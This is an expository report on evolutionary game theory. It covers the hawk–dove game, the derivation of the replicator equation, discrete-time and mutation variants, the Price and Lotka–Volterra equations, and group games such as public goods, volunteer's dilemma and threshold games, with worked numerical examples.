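# Replicator dynamics with group-dependent payoffs

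## Strategies, payoffs and population shares

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how competing types of behaviour spread or die out in a population when the success of each type depends on what the others do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s, largely to understand how animals fight. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers have since used it to study customs and norms, which people learn from one another rather than inherit. Its best-known tool is the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its success is above or below the average. One small example is enough to explain the game, payoffs and population shares that go into the equation.

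In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result for one participant, called a player, depends on what the others do. A strategy is a course of action open to a player, and the payoff is the number that the game assigns to a player, given that player's strategy and those of the others. The payoff can stand for money or food, but for animals it usually stands for Darwinian fitness, roughly the expected number of surviving offspring. When players meet in pairs and each has only a few strategies, all the payoffs fit into a payoff matrix, a table with a row for each of the player's strategies, a column for each of the opponent's, and the player's payoff in each cell.

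### The hawk–dove game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the hawk–dove game, in which two animals of the same species compete for a resource, such as a patch of territory. Each animal behaves as either a hawk or a dove. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two hawks meet, they fight, and each is equally likely to be injured. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the resource and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two doves share the resource equally.

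Call the value of the resource V and the cost of an injury C. A hawk that meets a hawk gains V half the time and loses C half the time, which averages (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove gets 0. Two doves get V/2 each. With a prize worth 2 and an injury that costs 4, the payoff matrix is:

| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| a dove earns | 0 | 1 |

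The better strategy depends on the opponent. Against a dove, a hawk gets 2 and a dove gets 1. Against a hawk, a hawk loses 1 on average and a dove gets nothing. An animal's expected payoff therefore depends on which kind it is likely to meet, and so on how common each kind is.

The population state records exactly this. It is the list of shares x₁, ..., xₙ of the strategies in a population, which add up to 1. With only two strategies a single number will do: if hawks have share x, doves have share 1 − x. Assume also that the population is well-mixed, meaning that chance draws each animal's opponents from everyone. Then any animal, hawk or dove, meets a hawk with probability x and a dove with probability 1 − x, and its expected payoff is the average of the two entries in its row, weighted by those probabilities:

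- for a hawk, x · (−1) + (1 − x) · 2 = 2 − 3x
- for a dove, x · 0 + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x

When one animal in ten is a hawk (x = 0.1), a hawk can expect ten contests to include nine meetings with doves, worth 18 in total, and one fight, worth −1, for an average of 1.7 per contest. A dove can expect to share the prize nine times and retreat once, for an average of 0.9, so hawks do almost twice as well. When nine animals in ten are hawks (x = 0.9), a hawk can expect one easy win and nine fights, for an average of (2 − 9)/10 = −0.7. A dove can expect to retreat nine times and share once, for an average of 0.1, so doves now do better under the same payoff matrix.

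The population's average payoff is the sum of the strategies' expected payoffs, each weighted by the strategy's population share. Here that is x(2 − 3x) + (1 − x)(1 − x), which simplifies to 1 − 2x².

| share of hawks | a hawk expects | a dove expects | population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.62 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

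(In the first row the hawk's figure is for a lone newcomer among doves, and in the last row the dove's is for a lone dove among hawks.)

A payoff is frequency-dependent if it changes with the shares of the strategies in the population. Both payoffs in the table are frequency-dependent, since hawks and doves both do worse as hawks become more common. The reversal happens because the hawks' payoff falls faster. Each extra percentage point of hawks lowers a hawk's payoff by 0.03 and a dove's by only 0.01, and the two payoffs are equal when hawks are half the population. The average payoff, in the right-hand column, is highest when everyone is a dove and earns 1. A single hawk also earns the most in that population, so nothing in the setup moves a population towards the state with the highest average payoff.

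Even when payoffs depend on population shares, the same strategy can do better at every share. The difference between a hawk's expected payoff and a dove's is (V − Cx)/2, which can become negative only if the cost of injury C is greater than the value of the prize V. If C falls from 4 to 1, the difference becomes 1 − x/2, so hawks do better than doves at every share x. Payoffs still fall as hawks spread, however, and each hawk gets only 0.5 in a population made up entirely of hawks.

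The same calculation applies to n > 2 strategies. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff to strategy i against strategy j, then the expected payoff of strategy i in population state x is fᵢ(x) = aᵢ₁x₁ + ... + aᵢₙxₙ, and the average payoff is f̄(x) = x₁f₁(x) + ... + xₙfₙ(x).

Both formulas assume random meeting and a very large population. In a group of ten animals with one hawk, the hawk never meets another hawk, so it earns 2 per contest instead of 1.7. In a population of millions, the fact that an animal cannot meet itself makes no visible difference. The population must also be large because the equations need shares that change smoothly, while shares in a small group change in jumps, one animal at a time.

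The round numbers do not cause the flip in the ranking either. Later texts usually credit the hawk–dove game to *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), although that paper contains neither a dove nor a matrix in V and C. The British biologist John Maynard Smith and the American George Price wanted to know why snakes wrestle without using their fangs and why deer do not gore a rival that turns away. The accepted explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price suspected that it benefits the individual, and they tested the idea by having a computer run two thousand contests for each of the fifteen pairings of five strategies. A win scored +60, a serious injury −100 and a scratch −2, and a contestant that escaped serious injury earned up to 20 more for time and energy saved.

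One strategy, "Hawk", always fights dangerously. Another, "Mouse", never does, and retreats from any opponent that does. Against mice, the average payoff was 80.0 for a hawk and 29.0 for a mouse. Against hawks, it was −19.5 for a hawk and 19.5 for a mouse, and almost all of the mouse's payoff was the bonus for a quick exit. In a well-mixed population of only hawks and mice, the two strategies would have equal expected payoffs when about 57 per cent of the population were hawks.

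The principle is also older than game theory. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher asked why so many species produce about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered by counting grandchildren. The average member of the rarer sex has more descendants than the average member of the other sex. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) credits the biologist William Hamilton with the first explicit use of game theory for payoffs of this kind, in a 1967 paper that was also about sex ratios.

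### From a player who chooses to a population that carries strategies

In classical game theory, a rational player of the hawk–dove game knows the payoff matrix, considers what the opponent will do, and picks the strategy they expect to give the highest payoff. In evolutionary game theory, each member of the population carries a strategy and acts on it without having to decide, and strategies with high payoffs become more common. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists several ways this can happen, including inheritance, learning, copying and even infection. The theory studies how payoffs depend on the population shares of the strategies and how those shares change in response to the payoffs.

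The question here is which strategies will be common later, rather than what a player should do, and the two answers may differ. A rational player might see that a world of hawks is bad for everybody, hawks included, but a population has no such foresight. However, the theory now also covers organisms that cannot choose strategies rationally, and biologists have applied it to micro-organisms and to trees that compete in height.

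The number x has two interpretations. In the classical version, a player acts as a hawk with probability x, which is called a mixed strategy. In the population version, a fraction x of the animals are hawks all their lives. An animal about to meet a random opponent faces the same odds either way. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, describe both interpretations and deliberately use the same mathematics for them, leaving the choice to whoever applies the model.

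The population interpretation predates its use in biology. In his 1950 Princeton thesis, the mathematician John Nash gave two interpretations of what was later named the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. In one, rational players who know the whole game work out what to do. In the other, which he called the mass-action interpretation, participants are repeatedly drawn at random from large populations and need not understand the game so long as they "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of their options. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, note that this passage appeared in none of Nash's other publications, and for decades few people knew of it. Biologists reached the idea independently. Price had sent *Nature* a manuscript on retaliation in 1970, which Maynard Smith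 admired but thought far too long. Maynard Smith later sought him out after finding that he had never published it, and their joint paper of 1973 popularized the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that, once everyone uses it, drives out any small minority using another. In 1978 Taylor and Jonker, two mathematicians in Canada, added an equation for how shares change over time, which that paper did not include. Geneticists and chemists had already encountered equations of the same form, and in 1983 Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named them in an article titled *Replicator Dynamics*. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, takes the word "replicator" from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who used it for anything that can give rise to endless copies and comes in variants that may differ in how many copies they leave.

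### How a share changes

The rate of change of a share is how fast it rises or falls. If the share of hawks goes from 0.10 to 0.11 in one unit of time, its average rate of change is 0.01. Because the shares always add up to 1, their rates of change add up to zero. With only hawks and doves, any rise in the hawks' share is therefore matched by an equal fall in the doves' share. The numbers of hawks and doves can both rise at the same time, but the share of the slower-growing type still falls.

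To get from payoffs to rates of change, the model needs a link between earning and increasing. Taylor and Jonker chose the simplest one available and let the payoff be the growth rate. In a short time Δt, each user of strategy i produces fᵢ(x)Δt additional users. Start with 100 hawks and 900 doves, where a hawk's expected payoff is 1.7 and a dove's 0.9, and let Δt be 0.01. Hawks grow by 1.7 per cent, to 101.7. Doves grow by 0.9 per cent, to 908.1. There are now more of both, but the share of hawks has gone up from 10 per cent to about 10.07 per cent and the share of doves has gone down by the same amount. (Fractions of an animal are harmless here, since the model deals in very large populations.)

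Payoffs can be negative because they measure only the effect of the contests. A hawk's expected payoff of −0.7 among other hawks is a reduction in its expected number of young. One can add a baseline for everything else in the animal's life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. A baseline that is the same for everyone raises each strategy's expected payoff and the population's average by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

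Even for animals, the link between a strategy's success and its increase is a simplification. Taylor and Jonker assume that animals reproduce asexually and pass on their strategy unchanged, so a strategy's increase matches its success. Sexual reproduction can break this link. Kuhn and colleagues describe models in which the reshuffling of genes between generations leaves the offspring of very fit parents no fitter than anyone else's, so a population's average fitness can fall. Sigmund acknowledges in his 1984 survey that the assumption of asexual reproduction looks unnatural, but says that in many important examples the model's essential behaviour is the same with sexual reproduction. He adds that biologists know too little about the genetics of behaviour to replace the assumption with a more realistic one.

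The gap between payoff and growth rate is wider for customs and opinions, because a person who benefits from a habit does not produce more people who have it unless others notice the habit and adopt it. This report treats payoff and growth rate as the same number until it introduces cultural transmission.

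## The replicator equation

Suppose that nᵢ members of a population use strategy i, and that the population has N members in all. If a strategy's payoff is its growth rate, its numbers change at the rate

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ fᵢ(x),

where d/dt means "rate of change over time". Adding up all the strategies gives the growth of the whole population, dN/dt = N f̄(x), because the average payoff f̄ weights each strategy's payoff by its share.

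The share of strategy i is xᵢ = nᵢ/N. Since nᵢ and N both change over time, the quotient rule gives dxᵢ/dt = (N · dnᵢ/dt − nᵢ · dN/dt)/N².

dxᵢ/dt = (N · nᵢfᵢ − nᵢ · N f̄) / N²

Cancelling one N and writing xᵢ for nᵢ/N leaves the replicator equation:

**dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))**

Taylor and Jonker derived it by this route in 1978. The factor xᵢ is there because new users of a strategy come from existing users, so a rare strategy gains share slowly even when its payoff is very high. The bracket is the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. With one hawk in ten animals, a hawk's expected payoff is 1.7 and the average payoff is 0.98, so the hawks' share rises at the rate 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072.

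The population's size does not appear in the equation because payoffs here depend only on shares. A population made up entirely of hawks, for example, has an average payoff of −1 and shrinks, but its share of hawks stays at 100 per cent. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, consider a looser condition. They show that if doubling everyone's numbers multiplies every payoff by the same factor, the population's size affects how fast the shares move but not the path they take.

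### What follows from the form

The shares keep adding up to 1, since the right-hand sides for all the strategies sum to f̄ − f̄ = 0.

An absent strategy never appears, since its rate of change is zero times something. A population of doves stays a population of doves, even though a lone hawk would earn twice as much as they do. In the other direction, a strategy that is present can shrink towards zero but never reaches it in finite time. (In a real population of ten thousand, a share of one in a million means that nobody is left.)

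Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, as with the baseline for the rest of an animal's life. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the same holds for adding a number to every entry in a single column of the payoff matrix, and the lecture notes *Game theory and replicator dynamics* work through the proof. All players meet the column's strategy equally often, so all of them gain equally. This makes it possible to simplify the hawk–dove matrix. Add 1 to the column for meeting a hawk and subtract 1 from the column for meeting a dove:

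| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk earns | 0 | 1 |
| a dove earns | 1 | 0 |

Shares change in the same way under this matrix as under the original, so in the replicator equation, hawk–dove is a game in which players do better by differing from their opponents.

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number changes only the speed of the dynamics. If the prize and the cost of injury both double, the population passes through the same states in half the time. The lecture notes wrongly extend this to multiplying each column by a different number. Doubling only the second column of the simplified matrix moves the point at which hawks and doves do equally well from one half to two thirds.

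The average also disappears when one compares two strategies with each other. The logarithm of a share changes at the rate (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ, which is fᵢ − f̄, and subtracting the same expression for strategy j gives

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = fᵢ − fⱼ.

The ratio of two strategies' frequencies therefore depends on their own payoffs, whatever other strategies are in the population. If strategy j earns more than strategy i in every population state, the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ falls towards zero and strategy i dies out. Bratus and colleagues prove this for matrix payoffs.

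### Two strategies

With only two strategies, at shares x and 1 − x, the first one's lead over the average is (1 − x)(f₁ − f₂), and the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂). In the hawk–dove game the difference in payoffs is (2 − 3x) − (1 − x) = 1 − 2x, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The hawk share's rate of change is 0.072 when hawks are 10 per cent of the population and −0.072 when they are 90 per cent. In a mixed population, the rate is positive when the share is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it, so every mixed population moves towards equal shares. Starting from 10 per cent, hawks reach 40 per cent after about 3.8 units of time and 49 per cent after about 8.4, and they approach 50 per cent without ever reaching it.

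For payoffs that come from pairwise meetings, the difference f₁ − f₂ plots as a straight line against x. A straight line crosses zero at most once, which leaves only a few possible outcomes. They depend on which strategy, A or B, earns more against each kind of opponent:

| earns more against A | earns more against B | what happens | example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A takes over from any mixed start | hawks, when an injury costs only 1 |
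| B | A | A and B coexist | hawks and doves, when an injury costs 4 |
| A | B | the start decides | the stag hunt |

(If B earns more against both, B takes over. If A and B always earn the same, nothing moves.)

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each then gets 4. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If a share x of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter expects 4x and a hare hunter 3, so dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3). The payoffs are equal when 75 per cent hunt stags, and the population moves away from that point, so stag hunting spreads if it starts at 80 per cent and dies out if it starts at 70 per cent. In hawk–dove, by contrast, the population moves towards the point of equal payoffs, at 50 per cent. In groups of more than two players, the payoff difference can be nonlinear in x, which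 can add further outcomes.

### Constant payoffs and falling averages

If payoffs did not depend on shares, the strategy with the highest payoff would always win. For example, if a population started with 10 per cent hawks and the hawk–dove payoffs stayed at their initial values, 1.7 for hawks and 0.9 for doves, the logarithm of the ratio of hawks to doves would rise at a constant rate of 0.8. Hawks would make up 99 per cent of the population after about 8.5 units of time. With the real, frequency-dependent payoffs, they make up 49 per cent by then.

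Bratus and colleagues show that with constant payoffs, the average payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs in the population, a measure of their spread, so it can never fall. This is the simplest reading of R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example with constant payoffs, the average starts at 0.98 and rises at the rate 0.058. In the hawk–dove game, it also starts at 0.98 but falls at the rate 0.029, because the added hawks lower everyone's payoff.

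The prisoner's dilemma is the starkest case. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator expects 3x and a defector 1 + 4x:

| share of cooperators | a cooperator expects | a defector expects | population average |
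|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(The defector's 5 in the first row and the cooperator's 0 in the last are for lone newcomers.)

Defectors earn more in every row, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x) is negative in every mixed population. Cooperators fall from 90 per cent to 10 per cent in about three units of time, and the average payoff falls throughout, from 3 towards 1. It falls even though the better earners are always spreading, because each new defector replaces a cooperator who benefited everybody.

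According to Bratus and colleagues, the average payoff rises if the two players in any meeting always receive equal payoffs. The simplified hawk–dove matrix has this property, and its average rises from 0.18 at 10 per cent hawks to 0.5 at equal shares. Under the original matrix, the shares change in the same way but the average falls. So the change in shares alone is not enough to tell whether a population is getting better or worse off.

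### One generation at a time

The equation assumes that growth is continuous, with births and deaths going on all the time. In annual plants and many insects, a whole generation reproduces and dies together. Suppose each user of strategy i leaves c + fᵢ offspring, where Hofbauer and Sigmund call c a background payoff that is the same for everyone and large enough to keep all these numbers positive. The share in the next generation is then

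xᵢ′ = xᵢ (c + fᵢ) / (c + f̄).

The change in one generation is xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/(c + f̄), which is the replicator equation's rate divided by the average number of offspring. Adding a constant to every payoff therefore now matters. With c = 2, hawks go from 10 per cent to 12.4 per cent in one generation, but with c = 20 they only reach 10.3 per cent. Multiplying everyone's number of offspring by the same factor has no effect, because a growth factor per generation corresponds to a continuous rate equal to its logarithm, as *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) explains. For example, leaving exactly one offspring each corresponds to a rate of zero.

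When the steps are small, the two versions give nearly the same result. However, *Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games* (2021) warns that stability in continuous time does not guarantee stability in discrete time. Taylor and Jonker had already found an example in a variant of rock–paper–scissors, in which each strategy earns 1 against one rival, loses 1 to the other, and loses a small amount ε against itself. In continuous time, a disturbed population spirals back to equal thirds. In their discrete version, with c = 1, each step overshoots the curve of the spiral, and the pull back to the centre does not outweigh this for any positive ε. With ε = 0.1, a small disturbance grows by about 13 per cent per generation. Raising the background payoff c shortens the steps, and for this ε the population spirals inward again once c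 exceeds 5.05.

With two strategies, whether the population settles depends on the process that produces the steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three discrete models that all become the replicator equation as the step length δ shrinks to zero, and apply them to games of the hawk–dove kind. Their model of reproduction settles at the balance point for any step length. In their second model, individuals copy others who earn more, and each step changes a share by δxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). For the hawk–dove payoffs used here, this model settles at one half only if δ is at most 4. At δ = 5, the population eventually jumps between about 28 and 72 per cent hawks, because so many individuals switch at once that the better strategy stops being better. Close to δ = 8, the largest step that keeps shares between 0 and 1, the movement is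 chaotic. The third model is a learning algorithm that multiplies each share by e to the power δfᵢ and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. It also stops settling at the balance point beyond δ = 4 and swings between two states.

Multiplying payoffs by 5 has the same effect as taking steps five times as long. So the size of the payoffs can determine whether the population settles in the second and third models, while in continuous time it affects only how fast the population changes.

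### Mutation, the Price equation and Lotka–Volterra

Mutation removes the rule that absent strategies stay absent. If qᵢⱼ is the probability that a parent using strategy j has a child using strategy i, the equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = qᵢ₁f₁x₁ + ... + qᵢₙfₙxₙ − xᵢf̄,

which reduces to the replicator equation when every child uses its parent's strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, if 1 per cent of children switch strategy, cooperation no longer dies out. It settles at about 1 per cent of the population, because defectors keep having a few cooperating children. Adding a constant to every payoff matters again, since more births also mean more mutants. With constant payoffs, this kind of model is known as the quasispecies model, which the chemist Manfred Eigen developed to study early self-copying molecules.

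The Price equation, which George Price worked out before his paper with Maynard Smith, splits the change in the average of any measurable trait, such as height, into two parts. The first is the covariance between the trait and the growth rate, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second is the average change in the trait within each line of descent. If the trait is the payoff itself, in a prisoner's dilemma with equal shares of cooperators and defectors, the first part is the variance of payoffs, 0.56, which would raise the average on its own. The second part is −1.31, because both cooperators and defectors meet more and more defectors, so the average payoff falls at the rate 0.75.

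If the trait is "uses strategy i", counted as 1 or 0, and children always copy their parents, the second part is zero and the first equals xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). The replicator equation is therefore a special case of the Price equation. Frank (2012) describes the Price equation as "simply a mathematical equivalence relation for total evolutionary change". It is true of any population, but it needs new data on growth rates at every step. The replicator equation adds an assumption about how payoffs depend on shares, so it can predict the whole future from the starting state, but it can also be wrong. The Price equation is especially useful when a population is divided into groups.

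The Lotka–Volterra equations are the ecologists' standard model of interacting species. They follow the number of each species, with an intrinsic growth rate rᵢ that the species would have when rare and alone, and a coefficient for the effect of each species on each other one:

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ (rᵢ + aᵢ₁n₁ + ... + aᵢₙnₙ)

A change of variables turns a replicator equation with n strategies into a Lotka–Volterra system with n − 1 species. Hofbauer and Sigmund give it as yᵢ = xᵢ/xₙ, which measures every strategy relative to the last one. From the rule for ratios, yᵢ changes at the rate yᵢ(fᵢ − fₙ). Writing the payoffs out in terms of the y's gives

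dyᵢ/dt = xₙ · yᵢ (rᵢ + cᵢ₁y₁ + ... + cᵢ,ₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁), with rᵢ = aᵢₙ − aₙₙ and cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aₙⱼ.

The factor xₙ in front affects only the speed. In the hawk–dove game, y is the number of hawks per dove, r is 1 and c is −1, so apart from speed dy/dt = y(1 − y). This is the logistic equation, which describes a single species growing until it fills its habitat, and here it levels off at one hawk per dove. In the lecture notes, the conversion goes the other way, from three species to four strategies. Numerically, the species settle at 1.321, 0.538 and 0.521, and the strategies at shares of 0.391, 0.159, 0.154 and 0.296. Dividing the first three shares by the fourth recovers the numbers of the species.

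One can also treat species directly as strategies, with the ecological coefficients as the payoff matrix. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) shows that for two types in a population of limited size, the shares follow the replicator equation for that matrix only if both types have the same intrinsic growth rate. In one example, the payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators die out when both intrinsic rates are 1. If the cooperators' rate is 1.5 instead, both types survive, with cooperators at about 18 per cent. The shares alone then no longer determine how the shares change, because the cooperators' higher intrinsic rate has a larger effect when the population is small. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that researchers have applied the equation's predictions to microbes and cancer cells without checking whether the intrinsic rates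 are equal, which has to be measured.

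## Payoffs that depend on the make-up of a group

In the hawk–dove game, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, each player meets one opponent at a time, and the population shares matter only because they set the odds of meeting each kind of opponent. In a group game, more than two people play at once, and their payoffs depend on how many members of the group use each strategy. For example, if five households share a well, the water each gets may depend on how many of the other four help to maintain it.

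Payoffs can also depend directly on the mix of the whole population. Bruegger (2005), in *Replicator Dynamics with Frequency Dependent Stage Games*, studies games in which the payoff matrix changes with the population shares. In the hawk–dove game, a hawk that meets a dove always gets 2, however many doves there are. By contrast, biologists have suggested that left-handers do well in fights because few right-handers have practice against them. If so, a left-hander's advantage over the same opponent would shrink as left-handers became more common. Bruegger's main example is corruption, which is safer when it is widespread. Suppose a bribe is worth 1 and the expected punishment is 2(1 − x), where x is the share of corrupt officials. An official then gains from taking bribes only if more than half of all officials take them, regardless of whom the official deals with.

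The replicator equation requires the expected payoff of each strategy in every population state. The payoff of Bruegger's corrupt official is already a function of x, but in a group game we have to average a player's payoff over all the groups the player might end up in.

### Averaging over random groups

Take groups of G players who use either strategy A or strategy B, and let x be the share of A in a well-mixed population. A player's group has G − 1 other members, and chance draws each of them from the whole population. The probability that exactly k of them use A is

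pₖ(x) = (G − 1 choose k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(G−1−k),

where "G − 1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k people out of G − 1. This is the binomial formula, which also gives the odds of k heads in G − 1 tosses of a biased coin. For groups of five in a population with 30 per cent A, it gives:

| others in the group who use A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

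Let aₖ be the payoff to a player who uses A when k of the others do, and bₖ the payoff to a player who uses B in the same company. The expected payoffs are the averages of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

f_A(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) aₖ and f_B(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) bₖ,

where Σₖ means the sum over all k from 0 to G − 1. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) Σₖ pₖ(x) (aₖ − bₖ).

With G = 2 there is only one other player, who uses A with probability x, so the formula is the same as for pairwise meetings.

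An individual's payoff still depends on luck, since two players with the same strategy can land in different groups. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, considers players who each take part in one randomly drawn group and then compare the payoffs they received. As the population grows, these chance differences average out, and the equation depends only on expected payoffs.

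The formula ignores the order of the players, although order can matter in a real group. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) gives the example of lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park that hunt in packs. Some drive the prey from the flanks while others lie in ambush, and the hunt succeeds more often when each lioness takes her preferred position. If groups form at random, one can average over the positions and still use the binomial formula. If players join groups with others of their own kind, the binomial probabilities no longer hold. A later section covers that case.

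The formula also assumes a very large population. At the opposite extreme, the population is a single group that produces a benefit everyone shares equally. Only contributors give something up to produce it, so they always get a lower payoff than non-contributors.

### The linear public goods game

A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide it. In the standard game, each of five players puts either 1 or nothing into a common pot. The pot triples, and all five share it equally. Each contribution therefore returns 0.6 to every player.

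| other contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a contributor earns | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| a non-contributor earns | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Both payoffs rise with the number of other contributors, but the difference between them is the same in every column. A contributor puts in 1, gets 0.6 of it back, and so earns 0.4 less than a non-contributor with the same other group members. The average difference is therefore −0.4 whatever the probabilities are, so dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x) and contributors vanish from any mixed population. Their share falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent in about 11 units of time. The population's average payoff is 2x, so it drops from 1.8 to 0.2 over the same period.

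This is the prisoner's dilemma for groups. The dilemma exists because the multiplier, 3, lies between 1 and the group size. A multiplier above 5 would return more than 1 to each contributor, and contributing would always pay. (Letting players stay out of the game altogether also changes the outcome, as the section on the strategy simplex shows.)

Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, argue that biologists have given this game far too much attention. They know of no public good in nature that grows in proportion to the number of contributors. The benefit of an enzyme that microbes release, for example, usually levels off as its concentration rises. The gain from contributing then depends on how many others contribute, so the averaging over groups matters.

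### The volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group. Alarm calls are a typical example: one animal takes the risk of calling, and the whole group escapes. Suppose everyone gains 1 if at least one member volunteers, and volunteering reduces a member's own payoff by 0.25. A volunteer then always earns 0.75, while a member who doesn't volunteer earns 1 if someone else does and 0 otherwise.

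A player's volunteering makes a difference only when nobody else in the group volunteers, which has probability (1 − x)^(G−1). Volunteers earn more than the others when this probability is above 0.25 and less when it is below, so the population settles where it equals 0.25. In groups of three, this means (1 − x)² = 0.25, so x = 0.5. In groups of five, it means (1 − x)⁴ = 0.25, so x is about 0.29. Such a state is a rest point, meaning that no share changes, and it is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

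| group size | share of volunteers at the rest point | groups with no volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

Larger groups have more potential volunteers but fail more often, because each member relies more on the others. Yet the average payoff at the rest point is 0.75 for every group size, since volunteers always earn 0.75 and non-volunteers earn the same there. In larger groups, a smaller share of members bears the cost of volunteering, which offsets the additional failures. In groups of five, the average payoff would be highest, at about 0.84, if 53 per cent volunteered, but non-volunteers would then earn more than volunteers and the share of volunteers would fall back towards 29 per cent.

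### Threshold games

Many projects need more than one contributor but not everyone. Suppose a group of five gets a benefit of 1 each if at least three members contribute, and each contributor pays 0.2 whether the project succeeds or not. One player's contribution matters only if exactly two of the other four contribute. With fewer, the project fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. The binomial formula gives this case a probability of 6x²(1 − x)², so contributing pays when

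6x²(1 − x)² > 0.2.

The left-hand side is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and peaks at 0.375 when x = 0.5. It equals 0.2 at about x = 0.24 and x = 0.76. Below 0.24, there are usually too few other contributors for one more to help, and contributors die out. Between 0.24 and 0.76, they spread. Above 0.76, the group usually reaches the threshold without any one player's contribution, so contributors decline. The rest point at 0.24 is therefore unstable and the one at 0.76 is stable. A population that starts with 20 per cent contributors ends up with none, and one that starts with 30 per cent ends up with 76 per cent. In the stable mixed state, about 91 per cent of groups reach the threshold and the average payoff is about 0.75.

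Replacing the random groups with an average group would give the wrong payoffs here. If 60 per cent of the population contribute, the average group of five has three contributors, which is enough to reach the threshold. But only 68 per cent of groups reach it, because the others draw fewer than three contributors by chance. The replacement would work in the linear game, because a group with one contributor fewer than average loses exactly as much as a group with one more gains.

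The number of contributors that the project requires determines both where the population can start and where it ends. With the same cost and benefit, in groups of five:

| contributors required | contributors die out if they start below | otherwise they settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (they spread from any mixed start) | 33% |
| 2 | 6% | 55% |
| 3 | 24% | 76% |
| 4 | 45% | 94% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% |

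The first row is a volunteer's dilemma and the last row works like a stag hunt. In the rows between, a more demanding project has more contributors once established but is harder to establish.

A temporary change in cost can have lasting effects. If the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.4, it exceeds the maximum of 0.375, so contributors do worse than non-contributors at any share and begin to die out. Once their share has fallen below 24 per cent, they continue to die out even if the cost returns to 0.2. Archetti and Scheuring call this hysteresis, meaning that where the population ends up depends on its history as well as on the present costs and benefits.

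### How many mixed rest points a game can have

The threshold game has two mixed rest points, which are states where every strategy is present and no share changes. A game with pairwise payoffs has at most one isolated mixed rest point, however many strategies it has. All n strategies earn the same at a mixed rest point, which gives n − 1 equations, and with pairwise payoffs these equations are linear in the shares. With three strategies, for example, strategies 1 and 3 earn the same along one straight line of states, and strategies 2 and 3 earn the same along another. Two straight lines cross at most once unless they coincide, in which case the rest points form a continuous line.

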